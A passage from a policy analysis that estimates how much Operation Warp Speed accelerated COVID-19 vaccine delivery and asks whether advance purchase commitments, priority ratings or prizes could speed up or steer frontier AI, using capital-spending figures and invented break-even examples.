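The paper credits the record speed of development only "partly" to OWS. Philipson, acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers under Trump, went further in RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed*, using the same totals to argue that senators' praise for the program understates its impact. But those totals come from a comparison with a world where vaccines and treatments never arrive, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from having them sooner. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024) is clearer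 about this, calling the lack of a successful vaccine the "worst case" counterfactual and also considering a faster rollout in early 2021.

In the summer of 2020 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that bringing vaccine distribution forward by one month would be worth $155 billion to the United States, and that a vaccine by 1 January 2021 would be worth nearly $2.4 trillion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a speedup of about 15 months, but the White House page doesn't give the comparison date, and there is no reason to think every month was worth the same.

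Ahuja and colleagues' estimate of $390 billion for three months works out to $130 billion a month. They now think this is too low, because they were too optimistic in assuming in August 2020 that treatments and other measures would halve the harm by the time a vaccine arrived. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the total American loss from the pandemic at $16 trillion, or around $800 billion a month.

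The pace of vaccination matters as well as the starting date. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections* calculates that if Americans had been vaccinated at half the actual daily rate, about 77,000 more people would have died by the end of June 2021. Half the injections would still have saved about two-thirds as many lives, probably because the people at greatest risk were among the first to be vaccinated. In March 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Epidemiological and Economic Effects of the COVID-19 Vaccine in 2021* projected that going from 1.5 million to 3 million doses a day would prevent 2 million infections that year and raise GDP by about 1 percent.

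### How little time the program had to save

At $155 billion a month, an $18 billion program pays for itself if it saves about three and a half days:

$18 billion ÷ $155 billion × 30 days ≈ 3.5 days

Counting only the $13 billion that the government had committed by the end of 2020, the program broke even if it brought vaccines forward by two and a half days. At Ahuja and colleagues' lower value of $130 billion a month, the break-even point is just over four days. D'Souza and colleagues use the $16 trillion estimate, by which the whole program cost less than one day of the pandemic.

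| Time saved | Benefit at $155 billion a month | Benefit per dollar of an $18 billion program |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $36 billion | $2 |
| One month | $155 billion | $9 |
| Three months | $465 billion | $26 |
| Six months | $930 billion | $52 |

The estimated return of $26 on the dollar is based on the assumption that the program brought vaccines three months sooner, so it isn't evidence of how much time the program saved. The pandemic was so costly that almost any acceleration would have been worth the money. Even a one-in-eight chance of saving a single month would have covered the cost. The true cost of the acceleration was also lower than $18 billion, because the government would have bought many of the doses anyway.

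The program's high return is a strong defense of the decision to spend the money in 2020. It is much less useful for judging whether the same tools would speed up AI, because it mostly reflects how much harm the virus was doing each month.

The calculation also assumes that the whole vaccination schedule shifts earlier. Giving the first injection a week sooner without increasing the doses available in any later week would prevent far less than a week's harm.

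### Pfizer without the program

The date of the first authorization depends only on the fastest company. If Pfizer would have finished in December 2020 anyway, OWS did not bring that date forward, however much it helped Moderna. The total number of doses includes every company's output, so helping a slower company can still increase it.

Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu argue in a 2021 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that state support on the scale Moderna received was not necessary for a very successful vaccine. Their example is the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. BioNTech had worked on mRNA vaccines for years and began its collaboration with Pfizer months before OWS existed. In April 2020 the companies' management predicted that they would be distributing finished doses late that year. The companies refused federal money for research, testing and production, and relied on Pfizer's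 existing American factories.

The best evidence that Pfizer would have been as fast without OWS is its April forecast, which it made before the program started and then met. An optimistic forecast can come true for reasons nobody foresaw, and Pfizer may already have been counting on large government orders. But any government would have wanted a working vaccine in 2020, so Pfizer didn't need OWS to expect buyers. The July order came too late to speed up anything before phase 3. The FDA's quick advice may have saved Pfizer time, but the agency could have given it without OWS.

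Defenders of the program mostly reply that it deserves some of the credit. Alex Tabarrok, one of Ahuja's co-authors, testified in the Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021* that 3 billion courses of vaccine in 2021 would be worth $17.4 trillion to the world. He credited OWS with "certainly not all" of that but a significant fraction. PolitiFact accepted that Pfizer and Moderna had different ties to the program, which might affect who could claim credit, but still found that the federal government was playing a significant role. Neither argument shows that Pfizer's vaccine was authorized sooner because of the program.

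The sceptics' case is weaker on supply. They show that one company could develop a vaccine without federal development money, but OWS aimed to secure 300 million doses. Pfizer built factories at its own risk, but not enough to supply the world in 2021, according to Ahuja and colleagues. Lincicome and Zhu also accept that the government made a large purchase commitment, though they don't count it as industrial policy.

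They add that OWS may have slowed Pfizer's production by sending scarce materials to its competitors, some of which still had no approved vaccine. Bown suspects that the priority ratings had the same effect. If so, the program's net effect on Pfizer's early output could have been negative. Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have helped it expand sooner.

The July order gave the United States a place in the queue for Pfizer's doses. Without it, more of the early supply might have gone to other countries, and Americans would have waited longer. The world would have had the same number of doses either way, so the order sped up access only for Americans. That gain may not have been large, since Time reported in late 2020 that the government might not have ordered enough to get ahead of other rich countries.

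Overall, OWS probably brought forward the first American authorization by somewhere between nothing and a month.

### Moderna without the program

Moderna depended on federal money for its large trials and early manufacturing, so without the program its vaccine would have arrived later than Pfizer's, and its arrival date is much harder to estimate than Pfizer's.

In a pessimistic scenario without the program, Moderna could not have afforded phase 3 until investors saw Pfizer's mRNA vaccine authorized on 11 December 2020. Moderna took 144 days to get from the start of phase 3 to authorization. If it had started on 11 December, the same 144 days would have ended on 4 May 2021, about four and a half months after the actual authorization.

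The delay could have been longer than that. Volunteers might have refused to risk getting a placebo once they could get Pfizer's vaccine, and Moderna would still have had to find factories and materials after everyone else. The delay could also have been much shorter. Moderna's early results might have attracted private investors or a foreign government in the summer of 2020, and Pfizer's trial results were public before its vaccine was authorized. If the program alone had been missing and Moderna had kept its award of 16 April, Moderna might have been able to start phase 3 nearly on time and would mainly have lacked the money to make doses early. In that case, a delay of one or two months seems a reasonable estimate.

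These dates are rough, but they show why Moderna matters more than Pfizer in judging the program. Moderna's vaccine was ready only a week after Pfizer's, and together the two companies could supply far more people in early 2021 than Pfizer could alone.

### The other four companies

The other four companies did little to speed up vaccination in the United States, but a lack of federal money was not the reason. In December 2020, officials expected three more applications within months, according to U.S. Medicine's *Operation Warp Speed Counts on Collaborations to Combat COVID-19*. Johnson & Johnson might file in January, AstraZeneca in late January or February, and Novavax by the end of March.

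Only Johnson & Johnson came close to this schedule, winning authorization on 27 February. Its contract called for 12 million doses by the end of that month, but manufacturing problems slowed the company down. Differences between AstraZeneca's factories led to errors in its trials, which Ahuja and colleagues say delayed approvals. Novavax's vaccine arrived after the shortage ended, and Sanofi had to redesign its vaccine.

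These companies might have been even later without OWS, but being less late doesn't help much if other companies have already met the demand. Ahuja and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the slower candidates would have gained from more money, though they can't believe that another $10 billion or so would have made no difference.

### Doses against the target

The first authorizations came before the January 2021 deadline, but doses arrived much more slowly than officials had promised. The goal was ambiguous. GAO describes it as 300 million doses with the first available by January 2021, and PolitiFact as all 300 million delivered by then. Slaoui, who had talked of a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, later told NPR that figure was simply the program's goal.

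Expectations fell during the autumn. Pfizer halved its target for 2020 to 50 million doses worldwide, about 20 million of them for the United States. General Perna, the head of operations, expected Pfizer and Moderna together to deliver 20 million by the end of the year. By 11 January, 7.7 million Americans had received a first dose.

The 63.7 million doses released by 31 January were about 32 percent of the 200 million due by the end of March. A little under half the time between Pfizer's authorization and that deadline had passed. D'Souza and colleagues write that Pfizer and Moderna each owed 200 million, but GAO gives that figure for both together. To meet the deadline, the companies needed to average 2.3 million doses a day for the next two months.

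GAO blamed a shortage of factories, delays in getting materials, and a lack of trained workers. Slaoui wished Pfizer had been more open with the government about its problems, but did not think the company had been slacking. "It's more because that's life in manufacturing of vaccines," he said.

Supply recovered in the spring. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2022) recounts that the Biden administration told states to open vaccination to all adults by 1 May, then moved the deadline up to 19 April. In the week ending 12 April, 1.9 million people a day became fully vaccinated. The administration attributed the earlier date to federal efforts to increase supply, some of which began after OWS's leader had left and the program had been renamed.

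The pace of these deliveries mattered far more than a few weeks' difference in the authorization date. In January 2021 the Trump administration's economists calculated that vaccination would make 60 percent of Americans immune by the end of August at 1 million injections a day, and by the end of April, four months sooner, at 2 million a day.

### A reasonable range for the months saved

Nobody seems to have measured directly how many months the program saved. Ahuja and colleagues come closest. They estimate that the United States would finish vaccinating in July 2021 with factories built before approval, and in October if companies waited for approval to build them. But that three-month gap is an assumption in their model. They chose it as a very ambitious time for a company to build capacity after approval, and they also ran a version with six months.

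Their reasoning does suggest an upper limit on the time saved. If a factory takes six months to build and approval is four months away, a company that starts now has vaccine in six months, while one that waits for approval has it in ten, so starting early saves four months. In general, starting early saves the shorter of the building time and the time left until approval. Their appendix mistakenly swaps the two cases. OWS placed its first orders with Pfizer and Moderna in July and August 2020, four to five months before authorization, so factories built because of those orders could not have saved more than about five months. Counting Moderna's April award raises Moderna's limit to eight months, though that money went mainly to development.

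The time saved can also be estimated from the delay Moderna would have faced without the program. Pfizer's and Moderna's first orders were for 100 million doses each. If both companies delivered at the same rate, a two-month delay at one would deprive the country of one month of their combined supply. A delay of one to four and a half months at Moderna would therefore have set the country back by roughly two weeks to two and a quarter months. If Pfizer's American deliveries had also slipped by three months because other governments had ordered first, the total could have reached nearly four months.

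OWS probably let the United States offer a vaccine to every adult by 19 April 2021 instead of between mid-May and mid-August, a gain of one to four months. Ahuja and colleagues' three-month figure falls within this range but doesn't confirm it, because they assumed that figure for a different comparison. At $155 billion a month, the gain is worth $155 billion to $620 billion. The program brought vaccines forward materially, which is the first premise of the case for copying it, but the evidence supports that premise for making and delivering doses and hardly at all for inventing the vaccine.

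The range depends heavily on how easily Moderna could have raised the money elsewhere, which nobody knows. It also depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Officials had awarded hundreds of millions of dollars before OWS, and they would probably have bought vaccines through another program once the trials succeeded, which would push the estimate towards one month. The range doesn't apply to other countries, because some of the doses that reached Americans sooner would have gone there instead.

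Hindsight probably makes the program look less useful than it was. Both mRNA vaccines worked, so the program's other four candidates added little speed. But in the summer of 2020, Ahuja and colleagues gave mRNA a 40 percent chance of failing as a technology. If it had failed, Pfizer's independently developed vaccine would have failed too, and any months saved would have depended on the companies that OWS was paying to try other technologies.

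## Whether money or demand limits frontier AI

Operation Warp Speed saved time mostly by paying for things that vaccine companies would not have paid for so early. Economists use "additionality" to mean the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public money. In 2020, additionality was probably large for Moderna's early doses and close to zero for Pfizer's trials. A similar program for frontier AI would save time only if it found companies that, like Moderna, would not otherwise spend as early, or if the government could supply something other than money.

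### Five conditions for a crash program

D’Souza and colleagues list five conditions that a problem should meet before a government tries a program like OWS:

- The problem matters to the whole nation, and the government is willing to make it a top priority.
- It is urgent. Losses mount every week, and there is often a deadline after which a solution loses much of its value.
- Solving it takes unusual coordination across agencies and industries.
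- The technological goal is well defined, and the basic science behind it is fairly settled.
- The commercial market is inadequate, meaning that a solution is worth far more to society than its maker could earn from it.

The race with China gives supporters of an AI program a reasonable case that it is important and urgent. It is less clear that AI has a goal as definite as a vaccine's. The market condition is the hardest for AI to meet.

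COVID-19 vaccines were a clear case for public money. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that capacity installed early in the pandemic was worth $5,800 a course to the world, while the United States paid at most $40, so the makers could collect less than 1 percent of the value they created. D'Souza and colleagues think public money may be less necessary for a cancer cure, because whoever finds one will earn so much. The Institute for Progress also doubts that the OWS model would speed up new consumer products such as smartphones, because nobody knows in advance what buyers will want.

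### How much private money is already there

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar total of $745 billion in July. Not all of this spending is for AI, but data centers are the main reason for the increase.

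At that rate, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day, so they spend $18 billion, the usual official figure for the cost of OWS, in about nine days.

If the government gave the companies $18 billion and they cut none of their own spending in response, their total spending for 2026 would rise by 2.4 percent. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, which implies growth of about 80 percent a year. At that pace, they would reach the higher level without the subsidy about two weeks later. If they used half of the subsidy to replace their own money, it would put them about one week ahead.

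The companies have promised to spend far more in later years. In July, Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion of commitments by the same four, according to *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. By the end of October the count had passed $3 trillion with Oracle included, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. About $1.3 trillion was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some unrelated items, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

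Model developers also have plenty of customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is nearly as much as the whole vaccine program cost. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

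A company that pays extra for computing power at short notice probably has more demand than it can serve. A government order for more AI services would add to that unmet demand.

### What AI companies already do without a subsidy

OWS had to pay vaccine makers to build factories before the trial results came in. AI companies and their suppliers already sign leases on data centers for models that have not been trained yet. Meta has more than $800 billion in commitments, nearly half of it for data center leases that have not started, and some of those leases run for 30 years.

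Companies can afford to build data centers partly because a data center is a less risky investment than a vaccine factory. If a model disappoints, the owner can use the same chips to train another one or rent them to someone else. A factory built for a failed vaccine was harder to convert, and demand for vaccines was temporary.

OWS also paid six companies to pursue the same goal at once. In AI, investors and customers already fund parallel efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete to build the most capable model. If one falls behind, the others can continue. Public money for parallel efforts would therefore mostly pay for competition that already exists.

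### Where private money could fall short

Even in a healthy market, private incentives may produce an innovation too slowly for a government's purposes. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a company may get a similar price whether it sells a product today, in a year or in five years, while finishing sooner can multiply its costs.

This describes vaccines better than AI. An AI company that finishes a year late will probably lose its customers to a rival's better model, so it already has a strong reason to hurry. A government that fears losing a military lead to China might still value finishing a month sooner more than any investor does, so the market condition could hold in part, even for very profitable companies. But the government would need to find something that extra money could speed up, and the companies are already trying to buy most of the obvious things.

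The boom could also end. Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, yet both now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028. Until then, it plans to have suppliers finance some of its projects and customers pay in advance. Anthropic depends even more on growth. It has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

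If lenders lost confidence, frontier AI might meet the market condition after all, and government orders could keep construction going. That is a reason to prepare a plan, but not to spend public money while investors are still willing to spend theirs. Existing leases would also delay a collapse, since companies can't easily get out of them.

The case for public money is probably strongest for a company in Moderna's position, one that investors in the boom have overlooked. In AI, that might be a start-up with an unusual approach or a supplier of parts. A supplier has to decide whether to build a plant that pays off only if the boom lasts for years, and it bears the loss if AI companies stop ordering.

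### What limits the pace instead

If the companies can raise the money they need, the remaining limits are things that money can't buy quickly. The table matches each limit with the closest tool from OWS.

| Limit on frontier AI | Nearest tool from OWS | What the tool did in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Priority ratings and early payment for factories | Put vaccine makers' orders first and helped expand or build 27 facilities |
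| Memory | Payments to suppliers to expand | Gave Cytiva $32 million for vaccine materials and equipment |
| Power | Removal of government delays | Sped up FDA advice and the signing of contracts |
| Computing time for experiments | None that applies directly | |
| Skilled people | Faster visas and borrowed staff | Brought in foreign technicians and lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants |
| Research ideas | Several approaches at once | Backed six vaccines based on three technologies |

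Chip supply is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A government could help pay for new chip plants, but these take years to build, so the money would do little for the next generation of models.

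A priority rating would work sooner, but it would mostly change which buyers get chips first. In 2020 the ratings moved vaccine makers ahead of companies making other drugs. Most other buyers of advanced AI chips are AI companies, so a rated order for one developer would slow down its rivals. That would speed up frontier AI only if officials gave the chips to a company that used them better.

Memory chips have more customers outside AI, so a priority rating could take supply from phone and computer makers. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. Those agreements are a private version of OWS's advance orders. A government could add its own orders if memory makers still doubted that demand would last, but it would first have to check that they weren't already planning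 to expand.

Power is the limit on frontier AI where government itself can most plausibly cause delay. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic's research institute, names chip fabrication and the pace of grid expansion as possible constraints on AI. The Institute for Progress suggests that a future Operation Warp Speed should look for procedural rules to streamline, such as environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, and it lists a resilient power grid among the problems the model might suit. Faster permits would cost little, but they can save only the time that permits now take, and a data center also needs generators, transformers and power lines.

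### Computing time for experiments

Chips limit AI in more ways than by capping the size of the largest models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

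The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov argued in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less computation to reach the same capability, through better methods or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. Combined with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, that would make algorithms responsible for about two-thirds of the growth in effective computing power. The comparison is rough because worldwide chip sales are a poor guide to how much computation one company uses to train a model.

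Chips still matter because researchers need them to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some ideas prove useful only in large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other methods that depend on computing power did little or even hurt performance at smaller scales.

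Epoch AI also discusses a counterexample, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours even though export controls limited its access to advanced chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do that in under 12 days. But the chip-hour figure covers only the final training run, not the computing used for research.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the need for large experiments to slow progress only slightly. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and over such short periods growth in computing power doesn't distort the measurements much.

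OWS had no tool for this problem, because vaccine trials had to wait for infections, not equipment. A government could give developers computing time or make them combine their chips, which raises the question of ownership. Companies could also divide their existing chips differently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean want to slow AI down, and they estimate that capping such research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven takeoff by a year. If that is even roughly right, how a company divides its chips matters far more than a subsidy that adds 2 or 3 percent to spending.

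### People and ideas

Faster visas could bring in more AI researchers, as they brought technicians to vaccine plants. Lending government staff would help less, because few of them know how to train a frontier model.

AI systems are also taking over some of the work. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

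Speeding up one part of AI development has a limited effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and progress also depends on larger training runs and more data. If the same relationship held for larger gains, doubling the speed of engineering would speed up overall progress by roughly a quarter to a third.

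Outside estimates of the overall speedup are uncertain. AP (2026) reported in November, citing an evaluation by the research group METR, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

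By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Google attributed the model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may reflect different standards, since AI can help with many steps without making the whole process much faster. Either way, in October Google attributed its success largely to computing power, which money can buy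 only as fast as suppliers can deliver it.

The companies may also choose to go slower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on capability limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination on pacing, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If the labs adopted such limits, more chips would not speed them up, but funding for monitoring research might, because it would help them meet the conditions for moving on.

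A shortage of ideas is the hardest limit for a crash program to overcome. D'Souza and colleagues write that such programs can consolidate and apply new science but rarely generate it. They cite crash efforts in the 1940s to develop vaccines for anthrax and other exotic diseases, which failed because scientists didn't understand the biology well enough. Anthropic thinks that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, with mostly incremental progress in between.

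OWS's spread across several technologies could still be a useful model here. Frontier AI has several competing companies, but according to Anthropic all current frontier models use the transformer, so they share a risk much as several mRNA vaccines did. If progress with that design stalled, funding would do little to protect the companies. A government could pay researchers to develop alternatives that look too unpromising for investors, as OWS did when it backed vaccine technologies without a long record. This would mainly be insurance, since it would save time only if the transformer stalled. Anthropic thinks that is unlikely and has seen no sign of it in its own measurements.

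## Advance purchase commitments for AI

Investors already pay for most of what frontier AI companies want to do, so a government that copied OWS's advance orders would have to find something investors don't fund. It could promise to buy a general capability, such as an AI system that does research as well as a professional team; a public good, such as secure software, which protects many people but earns its maker little; or an input, such as chips or computing time. Each promise needs a specification that someone other than the seller can check the product against.

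### What a government could order

The specifications in this table are invented examples.

| Purchase | Sample specification | Could an outsider check delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | An AI system that completes 90 percent of 200 secret machine-learning projects, each a month's work for a professional team, to a standard that expert judges rate as equal to the team's | Partly. Judging would take months, and the projects would have to stay secret |
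| Secure software | A replacement for a widely used program that passes all the original's tests and comes with a computer-checked proof that it has no memory errors, a common cause of security holes | Yes. Anyone can run the tests and the proof checker |
| Verification tool | A device that tells with 99 percent accuracy whether a data center is training AI models or only running them, while the operator tries to fool it, and without revealing the operator's data | Mostly. Hired attackers can test it but may miss tricks that a foreign state would find |
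| Defensive system | Software that finds and repairs 95 percent of the flaws that testers plant in a copy of a hospital network, without interrupting service | Mostly. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
| Chips | 1,000 chips that run a named AI model on half the electricity of the best chip on sale when the contract is signed | Yes. A laboratory can measure both |
| Computing time | 10 million chip-hours over a year, available to university researchers within a week of a request | Yes. The researchers know whether their programs ran |

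General capability is the hardest kind to specify in a contract. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would also beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary person in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so the company would demand payment and the government could reasonably refuse.

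Secure software is much easier to check but harder to make. The Institute for Progress (2025) points out that it took five years to prove the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, though AI should speed up such work. A proof shows only that a program matches its written description, which can be wrong.

A government can easily check that it received the computing time it ordered, but the order may not increase the total supply. A cloud company with no spare chips can fill the order only by turning away another customer.

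### A training run that companies would pay for anyway

Suppose a company plans a training run that costs $5 billion and has an 80 percent chance of producing a capability that the government wants. If the run works, the company will earn $20 billion from customers. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its expected revenue is:

80% × $20 billion = $16 billion

Suppose a company expects a training run to bring in more than three times its cost, so it goes ahead. If the government promises $2 billion to any company that reaches a given capability, and this company has an 80% chance of doing so, its expected revenue rises by $1.6 billion. The government expects to spend that $1.6 billion and gets the same model on the same day as it would have without the promise.

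The promise could have some effect if it came with a deadline. Suppose the company could finish two months sooner by paying $1 billion extra for chips, and that beating its rivals by two months would bring in another $1 billion if the run works. With an 80 percent chance of success, the extra revenue is worth only $800 million on average, so the company doesn't rush. A $250 million bonus for succeeding by the earlier date would raise that average to $1 billion (80 percent of $1.25 billion), enough to cover the extra spending.

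The bonus therefore has an expected cost of $200 million for a two-month speedup, which might be a good price. But the company can speed up only if it can buy the chips, and while chips are scarce it would mostly outbid another AI company for them. A company that was already going to beat the deadline would also collect the bonus without speeding up.

### A verification tool that nobody would pay for

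If countries ever agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying. Verification tools would let an inspector check how a data center uses its chips without seeing its secrets. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches, such as metering a data center's power use or rerunning a small sample of its work. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification, and most of the methods don't yet have a working prototype.

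Suppose one such tool costs $200 million to develop, has a 25 percent chance of working, and would sell for a total of $50 million if it did. (These numbers are invented too.) On its own, the project has an expected revenue of $12.5 million, so no company would start it for the money. By the break-even rule, the reward for success has to be at least:

$200 million ÷ 25% = $800 million

Customers would provide $50 million, so the government would have to promise a top-up of $750 million. The government would pay nothing 75 percent of the time, so its expected cost would be $187.5 million.

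The promise is worth making if a working tool would be worth more than $750 million to the public, which depends on whether anyone uses it. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that governments will sign an agreement that needs the tool, it has to be worth more than $7.5 billion if they do.

A $750 million top-up would attract only one team. If two teams entered with independent chances of success and split the reward when both succeeded, each would expect to receive $175 million, less than its costs. Attracting both would take a top-up of about $864 million. The chance of getting a working tool would then be about 44 percent, and the government's expected cost would be $378 million.

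Few teams in such a small field could raise $200 million on a one-in-four chance of success, so a government would probably have to combine push and pull funding. If it paid 85 percent of the costs directly, as Ahuja and colleagues advised for vaccines, the team would need to raise only $30 million and the top-up would fall to $70 million. The government's expected cost would still be $187.5 million, but it would lose $170 million if the tool failed.

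### Steering AI and speeding it up

In the first example, the government expects to spend $1.6 billion and changes nothing. In the second, it expects to spend about an eighth as much for a one-in-four chance of something that would not otherwise exist. The numbers are invented, but the difference comes from the market. An advance order can have a large effect on work that customers don't already reward, but otherwise it changes little.

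The Institute for Progress also distinguishes the amount spent on AI from the kinds of research it funds. It accepts that private companies are spending trillions of dollars, but argues that they neglect reliability, security and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). A government can therefore use purchase commitments to steer AI research more easily than to speed it up.

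Steering AI development can also change its pace. The Institute for Progress thinks that unreliable models are delaying military use of AI, so buying reliability research might speed up adoption. Verification tools could have the opposite effect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and colleagues want verification partly so that countries could agree on narrow limits instead of stopping altogether.

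### American proposals and contracts

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It mainly asked for contracts, rather than the state laboratory the name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the executive branch would work out the details. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the program had to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies," and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry.

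The proposal is therefore closer to OWS than to nationalization. It does not specify whether companies would be paid for trying or only for succeeding. If the government simply paid the leading companies to continue, it would be in much the same position as in the training-run example.

The Commission also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating, the highest priority, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The vaccine makers had only the lower DO rating. A DX rating could put data centers ahead of other buyers of generators and transformers, but it would not determine which AI company got scarce chips if all of them had the rating. In February 2025 the commissioners were still promoting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Kuiken said of the contracts only that the executive branch would have to design them.

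The Department of Defense already buys from frontier AI companies on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military work. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took little more than a day to bring in $200 million in revenue. A contract of that size can interest a company in military uses but can hardly change the pace of its main research.

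Proposals for AI safety rely more on pull funding. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress suggested that defense and intelligence agencies write target product profiles for interpretability, stating what they need to understand about a model. The government could then offer prizes or promise to buy tools that met the profile. Writing the profile would be difficult, because researchers can produce convincing but wrong explanations of a model's behavior. A buyer could instead ask for something testable, such as a tool that finds backdoors a separate team has planted in a model.

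In August 2026, Fist and colleagues at the same institute proposed prizes for verification technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would run them with a new consortium of companies and philanthropists. A 2010 law already lets federal agencies offer prizes and accept private money for them. The proposal cites as a precedent ZPrize, an industry-funded contest that paid more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times.

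Prizes suit the search for an effective method. But Fist and colleagues see no clear commercial potential in much of this work, so a government that wanted the tools installed in data centers would also have to promise to buy them.

### Britain's order for AI chips

Britain has gone further than the United States in using advance orders for AI. In November 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, by AI minister Narayan (2025), promised up to £100 million for British AI chips once companies reached a performance benchmark. The news story *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reported that ministers had modeled the promise on the government's COVID vaccine purchases. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, acknowledged that the sum "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending.

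The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised the purchase commitment to £150 million in June 2026. It covered inference chips, which run AI models after training. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that new hardware can be proven only in real use, and that many British companies will struggle to get beyond prototypes without an early customer. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* outlines the specification, which requires the chips to outperform the current state of the art.

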